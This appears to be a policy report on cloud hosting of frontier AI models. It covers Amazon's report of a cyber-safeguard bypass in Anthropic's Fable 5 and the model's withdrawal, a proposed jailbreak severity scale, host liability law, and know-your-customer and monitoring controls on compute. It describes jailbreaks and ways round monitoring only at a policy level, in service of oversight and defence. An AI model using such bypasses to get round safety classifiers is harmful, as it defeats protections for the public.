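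Before Fable returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. Opus 4.8 answers the blocked requests instead. But if Anthropic's tests are right, Opus 4.8 could also find the same vulnerabilities, so the fix probably did little to hinder attackers. The classifier also flags customers' harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Some users complained after the relaunch that Fable had become worse.

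Anthropic says researchers at CAISI examined the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If so, the Commerce Department's own testers thought highly of the safeguards whose supposed weakness had led the department to act. In July, the research group FAR.AI tested four frontier models under identical conditions and found that Fable 5's safeguards held, while those on two rivals' models were each broken for under $300 (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026)).

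### Why Amazon went to the government

Much of Amazon's conduct was responsible for a host. It tested a model it sold, found a weakness and told the lab. It also had a lot to lose from the withdrawal, since it owns a large stake in Anthropic, and its Bedrock service lost one of its main attractions.

Events on Bedrock fit that account less well. AWS began selling Fable 5 on launch day, and there is no public sign that it restricted the model after its researchers found the bypass. AWS said in its notice that it removed Fable because Anthropic asked. If Amazon thought its customers could use the model for attacks, it could have paused sales on its own cloud before calling the Treasury. Perhaps it thought a pause would achieve little while Anthropic sold the same model directly.

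Published accounts give little support to the idea that Amazon, which also has a stake in OpenAI, wanted to hurt Anthropic, a rival that was preparing to list its shares. None of them reports that Amazon asked for a ban. Amazon stepped back from the talks between Anthropic and the government after raising the alarm, and it assured customers in its notice that they could keep using Anthropic's other models "in full confidence". An Amazon engineer said some employees joked that the company had "snitched", but that is weak evidence of a plan to hurt Anthropic.

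An unplanned escalation fits the known facts best. The National Security Agency was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable's release, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. Anthropic had angered security officials by adding about 50 organizations to a list of Mythos users after the government had approved it. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, lists fear of unauthorized Chinese access as a cause alongside Jassy's warning. Anthropic was also fighting the Pentagon in court. Jassy almost certainly knew about the tension, even if he didn't expect an export order.

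So the call seems to have prompted action that part of the government already wanted. The same report about a lab in better standing might have led to a quiet fix. An administration source told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access instead of dismissing it as isolated.

Much of this story comes from unnamed sources. Two people familiar with Amazon described Jassy's calls, and they may have had reason to make the escalation look accidental. Unnamed sources also provided the details about the five other companies, the 90-minute deadline and the officials' complaints about Anthropic's attitude. On the record, Amazon has said only that governments often ask its advice on security risks and that it doesn't discuss those conversations. Anthropic has confirmed that the order followed a report by Amazon's researchers, and Bloomberg obtained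 a copy of Lutnick's letter.

Whatever Amazon intended, labs now know that a host's test results can lead to a model's withdrawal. The Miami Herald describes this as a new form of leverage over labs that depend on large cloud companies. This leverage is crude because Amazon couldn't control what the government did with the information or limit the damage to its own investment. The episode could still make labs warier of letting hosts test their models closely, which would be bad for safety.

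### A shared scale for jailbreaks

Part of the trouble in June was that Amazon, Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak was. When the controls ended, Anthropic announced that it was drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It soon published an early version, which scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
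|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools can already do the same | The output significantly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes months of specialist work | The technique is already public |

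The scores add up to a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A reviewer can raise the resulting level, for instance when a flaw has no quick fix, but can't lower it.

If a jailbreak provides no capability gain, scoring stops and it is rated CJS-0. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell just before then would have been serious, but the same output today would add no capability because every scanner detects the flaw.

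Anthropic said weaker models could do everything Amazon got from Fable in the June bypass, so the bypass would presumably have scored CJS-0. It's convenient for a lab to propose a scale that gives such a low score to the finding that shut down its model. But it's sensible to measure how much a bypass adds to what other models can already do, and a host could make that comparison before contacting anyone. The draft doesn't say who decides when a lab and a host disagree about the score, and it covers only hacking, not biological or chemical weapons.

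Anthropic also opened a channel for outsiders to report ways around Fable's cyber safeguards. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* describes the channel as unusually transparent. Researchers don't have to sign a confidentiality agreement and may report the same jailbreak to other affected companies, but Anthropic doesn't pay them. Most labs exclude jailbreaks from their reporting programs.

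The government has since worked on testing models rather than grading jailbreaks. By early August the White House had finalized a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced US models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*).

Work on the scale has moved to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that in November the Forum proposed a rating system modeled on CVSS, the standard scale for software vulnerabilities. The system grades jailbreaks on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, criteria that closely match those in Anthropic's draft. As of early December it is still a proposal, and the US government doesn't appear to have said what score, if any, would justify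 taking a model offline.

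## Whom does the law hold responsible for a hosted model?

Suppose a lab trains a model, a cloud company hosts it, and a software company builds a health app on it. The app tells a user that two medicines are safe to take together, and the user ends up in hospital. Laws written for AI put most duties on the lab and the app company and almost none on the host. The general law on compensation for injuries is more likely to apply to the host, particularly if it helped design the product.

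### Roles under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks, and for AI systems, the products that companies build with them. A model's provider is the company that develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark.

The definitions of importer, distributor and deployer reproduced in Springlex's *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain* refer only to systems. An importer brings into the EU a system that carries a non-EU company's name, a distributor makes it available further along the supply chain, and a deployer uses it for professional purposes.

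| Company in the example | Role | What it owes |
|---|---|---|
| Lab | Provider of the model | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training content, plus safety duties for the most powerful models |
| Host that sells the model under the lab's name | Probably none | Nothing under the rules for models |
| App company | Provider of the system | Telling users that they are dealing with AI, plus stricter duties if the app counts as high-risk |
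| Clinic that gives the app to its patients | Deployer | Duties on how it uses a high-risk system |

Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines for general-purpose models, a company that develops a model and uploads it to a repository hosted by another company is the provider. Offering a model in the EU for the first time through a cloud service also counts as placing it on the market. So if an American lab first reaches European customers through Bedrock, the lab still seems to be the provider.

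Bedrock doesn't quite fit the European Commission's example of a repository, because AWS also runs the models and charges for their answers. The Commission's *General FAQ* notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the definition of a provider depends on who developed the model and whose name is on it, and the hosts sell Claude under its own name.

A host that retrains another lab's model becomes its provider only if the change is large. The Commission's rough test is whether the retraining took more than a third of the computing used for the original, the same test Microsoft uses in its frontier framework. For a model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold would be 2 × 10²⁵, far more than a customer needs to tune a model on its own records. When a customer tunes a model through a host's service, it may be unclear which of them is modifying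 it. The Commission suggests that control of the weights may be an important factor, which could mean the host is the modifier, not the customer.

A host becomes a distributor when its marketplace offers a finished product, such as a health app. According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, a distributor becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it rebrands the system, substantially modifies it, or changes its purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. The original provider then no longer has a provider's duties, but it must cooperate with the new provider.

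If a lab outside the EU clearly excludes the EU from its model's distribution and the app company builds the model into a product for Europeans anyway, the Commission treats the app company as the model's provider. The app company would then have to document a model it didn't train. It's unclear whether a host that supplied the model would share that duty.

### Duties a lab can't meet alone

The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". Its provider must test it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. When AWS runs Claude, AWS owns the infrastructure and holds the records of customers' activity, so Anthropic can meet some of its duties only through its contract with AWS. If the health app's mistake were serious enough to report, Anthropic might not know about it unless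 AWS or the app company disclosed it.

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for models since August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a provider to recall a model, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025). Such an order would be addressed to the lab, but the host would have to switch off its copies, as with the American order against Fable 5.

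The rules for high-risk systems take effect later. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives the dates as December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and education, and August 2, 2028 for AI safety components in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The health app might fall in the second group if it counts as a medical device. Until then, its maker mainly has to tell users they are talking to a machine.

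### Compensation under the EU's new product law

None of this pays the patient's hospital bill, so the patient would seek compensation under the new Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853), which EU countries must put into national law by December 9, 2026. The directive covers products that reach the market after that date. Older products stay under a 1985 directive, and lawyers have long disputed whether it covers software.

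The new directive clearly covers software, including AI systems that customers use through the cloud. The patient has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that anyone was careless. The app company is the manufacturer, and the lab is probably a component manufacturer, since its model is part of the app. If both are liable, the patient can claim the full amount from either, and the companies can't remove that right by a contract between them.

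A host could become liable in several ways, though courts have yet to test them:

- **As an importer.** If the lab is outside the EU, the patient can also sue the company that brought the product or component into the EU. That could be the host's European subsidiary, if it was the first to supply the model there.
- **As a component maker.** Components include digital services that a product needs in order to work. An app that sends every question to Bedrock arguably depends on such a service. The patient would still have to show that the service itself was defective, for example because a filter failed.
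- **As a distributor.** A distributor can be liable if no responsible company in the EU can be found and it fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked. A large host should find this easy to avoid.

The importer rule matters most for models from labs that a patient can't realistically sue. A judgment against a small developer in China may be impossible to collect, while AWS and Microsoft have subsidiaries and assets in Europe. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, but the app company remains liable if it builds such software into a product it sells.

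Courts can also order companies to disclose relevant evidence, and if a company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. This helps a patient who can't examine the model. But under zero data retention, the host may have no copy of the exchange to disclose, and the patient would have to rely on the app company's records or their own phone.

### A host is not a developer in California or New York

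California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier developers". According to the National Law Review, the law defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun training, a general model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Hosting a model doesn't meet that definition. On the natural reading, renting out the machines for a training run doesn't either, because the lab does the training.

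Most of the law's duties fall on developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* suggests that affiliates could include major investors. But the statute defines an affiliate by control, so Amazon's nonvoting stake in Anthropic probably doesn't make it an affiliate. Even if it did, Amazon's revenue would only help make Anthropic a "large" developer, which it already is, and wouldn't make Amazon the developer of Claude.

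A large developer has to publish a safety framework for its own frontier models and report serious incidents to the state. If Amazon trained a model above the threshold, it would need a framework for that model but not for the Claude models on Bedrock.

SB 53 would do little for the patient in any case. It concerns catastrophic risks, which the National Law Review describes as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, the law doesn't make developers liable for downstream harm. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation.

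New York's RAISE Act, like California's law, defines developers by whether they train models, so it leads to the same answer for hosts. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered companies that had trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million on computing for such training. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that amendments would bring it close to California's law, with the same 10²⁶ threshold and $500 million revenue test. It is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days.

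### The 10²⁶ threshold is losing its grip

Kaplan's disclosure that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations creates a problem for both states, because those models may not legally be frontier models even though some of them advanced the frontier. Anthropic would remain a frontier developer and keep its general duties as long as it had trained at least one model above that threshold. But SB 53 requires a transparency report only for a new frontier model, so Anthropic could lawfully release a very capable model below the threshold without one.

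ArentFox Schiff's *California Enacts Comprehensive AI Safety Law* notes that the count includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes as well as the first training run. It's not clear whether Kaplan counted the same way.

As methods improve, more of the capable models will fall below the laws' computing thresholds. If the computing needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two years. A model with that ability would fall below the two states' thresholds at once and below the EU's lower one by the second year. JD Supra cites a projection of about 30 models above 10²⁶ operations by 2027, which may therefore overstate how many capable models the laws will cover. California's technology department reviews the definitions every year and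 can recommend changes, and the European Commission can classify a model below the EU threshold as a systemic risk.

### Lawsuits against companies that fund, supply or host

In the United States, the patient would have to rely mostly on state law about negligence and defective products. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* is the best-known test of how far that law extends beyond an AI company to the businesses that support it. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. She sued the company, its founders and Google. The founders had worked on language models at Google before starting Character.AI, and in 2024 Google rehired them and licensed the company's technology.

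Google argued that it hadn't made the app. In May 2025, federal judge Anne Conway let the main claims against Google proceed on two grounds. First, Google could be liable as the maker of a component, because the suit alleged that Google had contributed to the underlying model and played a substantial part in integrating it into the app. Second, Google could have aided Character Technologies' wrongdoing, because the suit alleged that Google knew of the dangers from its own earlier work and still provided support, including cloud computing.

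A judge ruling on an early motion assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so Conway didn't find that Google had done anything wrong. No jury will decide whether Google did in this case, because Google and Character Technologies agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families.

*Garcia* gives little support for suing a company merely because it rented out servers, since Google's alleged involvement went much deeper. In the health app example, a host that only listed the model would have a good defense. The defense would weaken if the host's engineers had helped the app company choose the model, tune it on medical records and set its filters. Hosts increasingly sell that kind of help, as Microsoft does with Frontier Tuning.

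In December 2025, the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old Connecticut woman, sued OpenAI and Microsoft in a California court. Her son had killed her and then himself, and the estate alleges that ChatGPT fed his delusions about her. It accuses Microsoft of approving the release of GPT-4o, the model he used, despite knowing that OpenAI had cut safety testing short.

That theory depends on Microsoft's part in the decision to release the model, not on its data centers. If courts accept it, a cloud company that takes part in a lab's safety reviews could face claims that a passive host avoids. The Deployment Safety Board, where Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed models together, was a useful check, and it would be bad if legal risk discouraged companies from forming similar boards.

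Copyright holders have also sued Microsoft and OpenAI. The New York Times, which sued in 2023, alleges that Microsoft built the supercomputers OpenAI used to train its models on the newspaper's articles. In April 2025, a federal judge declined to dismiss claims that the two companies had contributed to infringement by users.

Older cases about online shopping may matter more for model catalogs. In *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020), a California appeals court held that Amazon could be strictly liable for a defective laptop battery sold by another company on its site, partly because Amazon stood between the seller and the buyer throughout the sale. In a 2021 case about a remote control, the Texas Supreme Court reached the opposite result because Amazon had never owned the product. A patient's lawyer could compare Bedrock to the marketplace in *Bolger*, but would first have to persuade the court that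 a model's answer is a product rather than a service or speech.

### What the contracts cover

The patient never signed a contract with the host, so the host's terms can't stop the patient from suing. Those terms mainly determine which company pays afterwards, and they favor the host. AWS and Microsoft leave customers responsible for how they use hosted models. AWS's standard customer agreement also requires customers to defend it against claims arising from their use of its services, and generally caps what AWS owes a customer at 12 months' fees for the service involved.

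Suppose the app company paid $60,000 for Bedrock over the year, and a court orders it to pay the patient $2 million. Even if AWS was partly at fault, the app company could recover at most $60,000 from AWS under the cap. If the patient also sued AWS, AWS could ask the app company to cover its costs. A startup might be unable to pay either sum, and that is when a patient has most reason to sue the host. Large customers can often negotiate better terms.

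The hosts do promise to protect customers against some claims. These promises, known as indemnities, date largely from 2023 and usually cover the host's own AI products:

| Host | Typical coverage | Other labs' models |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Copilot and OpenAI's models on Azure | Usually left to the lab's terms |
| Amazon | Its own models and AI services, such as Nova | Left to the lab's terms; Anthropic extended its own indemnity to Bedrock customers in January 2024 |
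| Google | Its own models and AI services, such as Gemini | Usually left to the lab's terms |

The indemnities cover claims that a model's output infringes copyright or other intellectual property. None is designed to pay for a patient's injury. They also come with conditions, such as leaving Microsoft's content filters on, which gives customers a financial reason to keep a safeguard. A host could do the same for physical harm by offering to share the cost of injury claims with customers who follow its safety rules.

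### Why Google signed the White House accord and other hosts didn't

On September 29, 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists them as Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle are not on the list. *'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026) confirms that Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign, although Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House lunch where the signatories agreed to it.

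*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks that each signatory promised: internal controls on its models, a team to verify that the controls work, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee them all. The White House published deadlines on December 3. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies must form the team, hire the auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by December 31. Minimum standards for the controls are due by January 31, 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

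Neither Microsoft nor Amazon is known to have explained why it didn't sign the accord. The accord is for companies "training and deploying frontier models", which could explain why Oracle didn't sign. That explanation is weaker for Microsoft, which says it is building a superintelligence lab. Nvidia did sign, even though its main business is chips. Microsoft and Amazon have both made other voluntary commitments, including the White House commitments of 2023 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models in 2025.

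*Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the signatories wrote that every company is responsible for "developing its own technology safely". On that principle, Google's promise covers Gemini but not the Claude models Google hosts, which are covered by Anthropic's promise. If the health app used Claude on Bedrock, an auditor would check Anthropic's controls even though Amazon didn't sign. If the app used Amazon's Ergo or a Chinese model, no signatory would have promised anything about that model.

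Even for Claude, the audit could miss part of the system, because AWS now operates some of the misuse monitoring on Bedrock and an auditor hired by Anthropic has no automatic right to inspect AWS. Anthropic could arrange access by contract.

The accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", and the signatories wrote that it may eventually make sense to turn its steps into law. If Congress enacted the same wording, hosts would still have few duties regarding other companies' models.

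### Should the duties fall on developers, hosts or both?

The case for regulating developers is that they can fix a problem once for everyone. If a model gives dangerous medical advice, the developer can retrain it, and every host can then serve the safer version. The developer also knows the most about how the model was trained and tested. A host with thousands of models in its catalog can't know each one that well. If the law held the host responsible for all of them, it would probably drop small developers' models and keep those from a few rich labs.

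But a lab often can't see how customers use its model on a host's machines, and it can't recall open weights. Some labs are also beyond the reach of the courts where the harm occurs. A rule that covered only developers would give hosts a reason to list cheap models from companies that nobody can sue.

A calculation shows why the details of shared responsibility matter. Suppose a model will cause $10 million of harm a year. Better training would cost the lab $2 million and halve the harm. A filter would cost the host $1 million and halve whatever harm was left. Doing both is cheapest for society, costing $3 million and leaving $2.5 million of harm. The table covers the case where each company looks only at its own costs and the two don't bargain.

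| Who pays for the harm | Who acts | Cost of precautions | Remaining harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lab | Lab | $2 million | $5 million | $7 million |
| The host | Host | $1 million | $5 million | $6 million |
| Lab and host, half each | Host | $1 million | $5 million | $6 million |
| Whichever company skipped its own precaution | Both | $3 million | $2.5 million | $5.5 million |

Splitting the cost of the harm equally doesn't get both companies to act. Once the host has its filter, better training would cost the lab $2 million and prevent another $2.5 million of harm, but the lab would save only half of that, or $1.25 million, so it would skip the training and pay its share. If the lab had to pay for all the harm whenever it skipped the training, it would face a $5 million bill and would choose to train.

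Bargaining can improve on these results. A lab that had to pay for all the harm would gain by paying the host $1 million to install the filter. Somewhat similarly, Anthropic insists on monitoring as a condition of selling Fable through other clouds. Bargaining works less well for a free open model, because its developer may have no contract with the host.

The last rule in the table also has drawbacks. A court would have to know what each company should have done, and there are few agreed standards for a host's filters or tests. If both companies took their precautions, the patient might get nothing for any harm that still occurred. The EU's product law avoids this second problem by letting patients claim compensation without proving carelessness.

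It seems most sensible to divide the duties by what each company controls. The lab would be responsible for training and testing, the host for the filters and monitoring it operates, and the app company for using a general model to give medical advice. If regulators can't reach the developer, the host could take on some of the developer's duties, as an importer does for foreign goods. Lawmakers would also need to protect hosts that test models and report what they find, or hosts may decide it's safer not to test.

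## Can clouds act as gatekeepers when customers can go to another seller?

A cloud company can turn away a customer it considers dangerous, but this achieves little if a competitor accepts the same customer. Refusals work much better against someone who needs tens of thousands of chips in one place than against someone who needs one account or a few rented machines, because few companies can supply that many chips.

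### The proposal to use clouds as checkpoints

In 2023, US cloud companies had no duty to verify who was renting their most advanced chips. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed borrowing a rule from banking. Cloud companies would identify any customer whose computing use passed a threshold, keep records, look for fraud and report customers who matched a high-risk profile set by the government. The government would update the threshold as training methods improved.

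Egan and Heim argue that rented computing is easier to control than chips. Nobody can recall an exported chip or limit its use, but a cloud company knows how much computing each customer uses and can cut off access at any time. Egan and Heim oppose a blanket ban on Chinese cloud customers, because China would then concentrate on building its own capacity or finding access elsewhere.

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, expanded the idea into four roles for a compute seller:

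- Securer: protecting model weights and customers' data from theft.
- Record keeper: storing information about who used how much computing, so that investigators can trace an incident later.
- Verifier: checking who the customer is and whether the work matches what the customer declared.
- Enforcer: slowing, pausing or ending service to a customer who breaks the rules.

Airlines do something similar when they check passengers' identities and refuse to let some of them board. Heim and colleagues consider record keeping and account cutoffs highly feasible, since cloud companies already do both. Security is harder, because ordinary measures stop opportunistic thieves but probably not hackers backed by a state.

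The proposal covers companies that rent out machines for frontier AI. It leaves out services that sell access to a finished model, so it would apply to a lab training on Azure but not to an insurer using Claude through Foundry.

### What a seller can see

Heim and colleagues sorted the information available to a seller by whether it already collects it and how easily a customer could disguise it:

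| Information | Does the seller collect it? | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, payment details, internet address | Yes | Often |
| Number and type of chips, hours of use | Yes, for billing | Hardly at all |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Yes, but the work becomes less efficient |
| How busy each chip is | Some sellers do | Yes, but the work becomes less efficient |
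| The customer's code and data | No | The seller doesn't normally look |

A seller can probably recognize a large training run without reading any code, because thousands of chips stay steadily busy and exchange a lot of data with each other but very little with the outside internet. That pattern may change, because some newer training methods have the model spend much of its time generating answers, which looks more like inference.

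In one set of experiments, software used such signals to tell ten kinds of AI model apart with 95 percent accuracy. Heim and colleagues warn that a 5 percent error rate may be too high in practice. At that rate, if a cloud company ran 10,000 large jobs and ten were unreported frontier training runs, it would get about 500 false alarms.

The seller also can't tell much about a model's purpose from these signals. A model for designing medicines and one for designing toxins could use the same chips for the same number of weeks. Confidential computing hides even more by running the work in a sealed part of the chip that the seller can't inspect, though the seller would still know how many chips the customer rented and for how long. It might one day let a customer prove that it ran a required safety test without revealing its code, but developers have yet to show that this works in commercial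 use.

### Controls on models already in use

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) looks at inference instead and rates 20 possible controls, mainly from the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and AWS. Fifteen use technology already on the market. They include counting each customer's tokens, tracing requests to an account, filtering answers, limiting request rates and suspending customers. Two more could be ready within about three years, two need further research, and one, measuring the energy used by each request, is speculative.

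"Deployable" here means only that a company offers the underlying technology. The ratings are also largely one person's judgment, although a second rater checked seven of them and agreed on five.

Ansari rates 13 of the 20 controls adequate against a user with few resources, but only three against a user with a state's resources. None is adequate against a state that runs the model on its own machines, because such a state doesn't need a seller.

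One of Ansari's findings favors giving cloud companies a role. A customer can retrain an open-weight model to stop it refusing dangerous requests, but retraining doesn't remove a separate filter or an account suspension that the host controls. These controls stop applying when the customer leaves that host. They also vary, since AWS sells a configurable filter while OpenAI offers a free checking service that customers call separately. A law that required only "output filtering" would mean something different on each cloud, and a customer could look for the weakest version.

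### What became law

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies and their foreign resellers verify the identity of every foreign customer. They would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. Critics objected that checking everyone would invade privacy and hurt American companies without stopping many attacks. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the Biden order behind the AI part of the proposal, and Commerce doesn't appear to have finalized the rule.

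California's SB 1047 would have applied to domestic customers too. A company operating a large computing cluster would have had to identify any customer renting enough of it to train a model covered by the bill, ask whether the customer intended to do so, and be able to shut down the machines that customer was using. The rule covered clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second, which takes roughly 50,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, mainly because it regulated models by their size and cost rather than by how they were used. SB 53, passed a year later, does not include these requirements.

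Congress has focused on foreign access. According to *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), the House voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to let the Commerce Department regulate remote use of controlled technology as it regulates exports. Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden had introduced a Senate version the month before. The bill wouldn't restrict anyone by itself, and the law firm Freshfields points out that Commerce would still have to choose which countries and products to cover. The research group IAPS argues in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate text defines cloud services too narrowly. The bill doesn't appear to have become law.

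Commerce went ahead without it. BIS (2026), the department's export bureau, announced an interim rule in November to stop customers from using data centers in third countries to get around chip controls. It took effect on November 19. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule controls the chips rather than the rental of computing power. A company needs a license to ship or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of those places.

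"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. Running at a third of their top speed for a year, they would perform about 8 × 10²⁴ operations, a little under the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. The limit is much stricter than California's would have been.

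Data centers already above the limit have until mid-February 2027, 90 days after November 19, to get a license if they want to keep serving those customers. The rule also applies to operators that start renting to these customers later, even if the chips arrived for another purpose.

In practice, this is a narrow know-your-customer rule, because an operator must find out who owns its customers to comply. But the rule depends on where the customer's parent company is based, not on what the customer is doing. A criminal group with a company in Europe could rent any number of chips without triggering it.

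The limit also applies separately to each data center, or to each group of data centers networked to work as one. A Chinese company could apparently rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators. It would struggle to train one large model across them, but it could run ten copies of a model it already had.

### One willing seller is enough

Suppose each seller independently refuses a dangerous customer 90 percent of the time. The customer needs only one of them to agree, so the chance of being turned away everywhere falls quickly as the number of sellers grows:

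| Sellers the customer can try | All refuse, if each refuses 90% of the time | All refuse, if each refuses 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% |
| 5 | 59% | 95% |
| 20 | 12% | 82% |
| 90 | Less than 0.01% | 40% |

The last row uses the number of companies serving models through OpenRouter in December 2025. Twenty sellers would each have to refuse 99.5 percent of dangerous customers to stop as many as a single seller that refuses 90 percent.

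One careless seller can supply customers whom several careful sellers would refuse. If four sellers each refuse 99 percent of the time and a fifth refuses only 30 percent, a customer who tries all five will be refused by all of them just 29 percent of the time.

Competition also weakens a seller's reason to refuse. If one of the twenty sellers turns the customer away, it always loses the sale, but it changes the outcome only if the other nineteen also refuse, which happens 14 percent of the time. A manager who says "they'll just go to someone else" is usually right in this example, and if every manager reasons this way, the refusal rate will fall well below 90 percent.

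### When sellers refuse the same customers

Real sellers don't decide independently. They check the same sanctions lists, read the same news and often buy identity checks from the same firms.

If a shared blacklist catches 70 percent of dangerous customers and each seller refuses two-thirds of the rest on its own judgment, each seller still refuses 90 percent overall. But the chance that all twenty refuse a given dangerous customer rises from 12 percent to 70 percent. If one seller ignores the list and relies on its own judgment, that chance drops to 47 percent.

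A blacklist therefore needs nearly every seller to take part, including those in other countries. Heim and colleagues suggest an international body modeled on the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. Countries that wanted the best American chips would have to make their clouds follow the rules. That would work only as long as the United States and its partners lead in chips. Sellers may also worry that sharing customer information breaks competition law, and Egan and Heim ask the government to publish guidance on this.

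A shortage of sellers helps gatekeeping most for the largest training runs. Heim and colleagues estimated in 2024 that a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take around 60,000 H100s for 90 days, though by their own assumptions the number should be closer to 38,000. Few companies can offer that much in one place. If only three can, and each refuses 90 percent of the time, the customer is stopped 73 percent of the time. A customer could split the work among sellers, but that would slow training, and keeping each seller's share below a tenth of the total would take more than ten sellers.

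This advantage could disappear. As methods improve, training a dangerous model will take fewer chips, and more sellers will have enough of them. A seller also loses little money by refusing a customer during a shortage, because another customer is waiting for the same machines, but in a glut it would be left with idle chips and loan payments.

Concern for reputation can also lead several companies to refuse the same customer, but rarely all of them. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler, and Apple and Google removed its app from their stores. Parler was back online about five weeks later with a small hosting company called SkySilk.

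### How enforcement has worked so far

Microsoft's best-known action against misuse of its AI service targeted a group it calls Storm-2139. The group collected Azure customers' login credentials that had been exposed online, used them to get into the Azure OpenAI Service, and sold that access to others. Users produced harmful images, including fake sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft noticed the abuse in July 2024, revoked the access and sued that December. A US court let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation, and in February 2025 the company named four of the people it believed were responsible, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

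Microsoft did more than a simple refusal would have by taking away the group's tools and identifying some of its members. This may have protected other clouds as well. But a know-your-customer check wouldn't have stopped the group, because the accounts belonged to real, paying customers. Only monitoring after sign-up could reveal that someone else was using them.

In September 2025, Microsoft disabled some services for Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit that it knew well as a customer. Seven weeks earlier, in August, the Guardian, working with two Israeli news outlets, had reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Microsoft said it hadn't looked at the customer's content. It found support in its own business records for parts of the report, including the unit's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands.

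This is the kind of evidence that Heim and colleagues expect a seller to have. The records were enough to confirm a suspicion, but only after journalists had raised it. By the time Microsoft acted, the unit had reportedly moved the recordings out of the Netherlands, and the Guardian's sources said it planned to transfer them to AWS. Amazon didn't comment. If those sources were right, Microsoft stopped the unit from using its service for surveillance that it considered a breach of its terms, but it didn't stop the surveillance itself.

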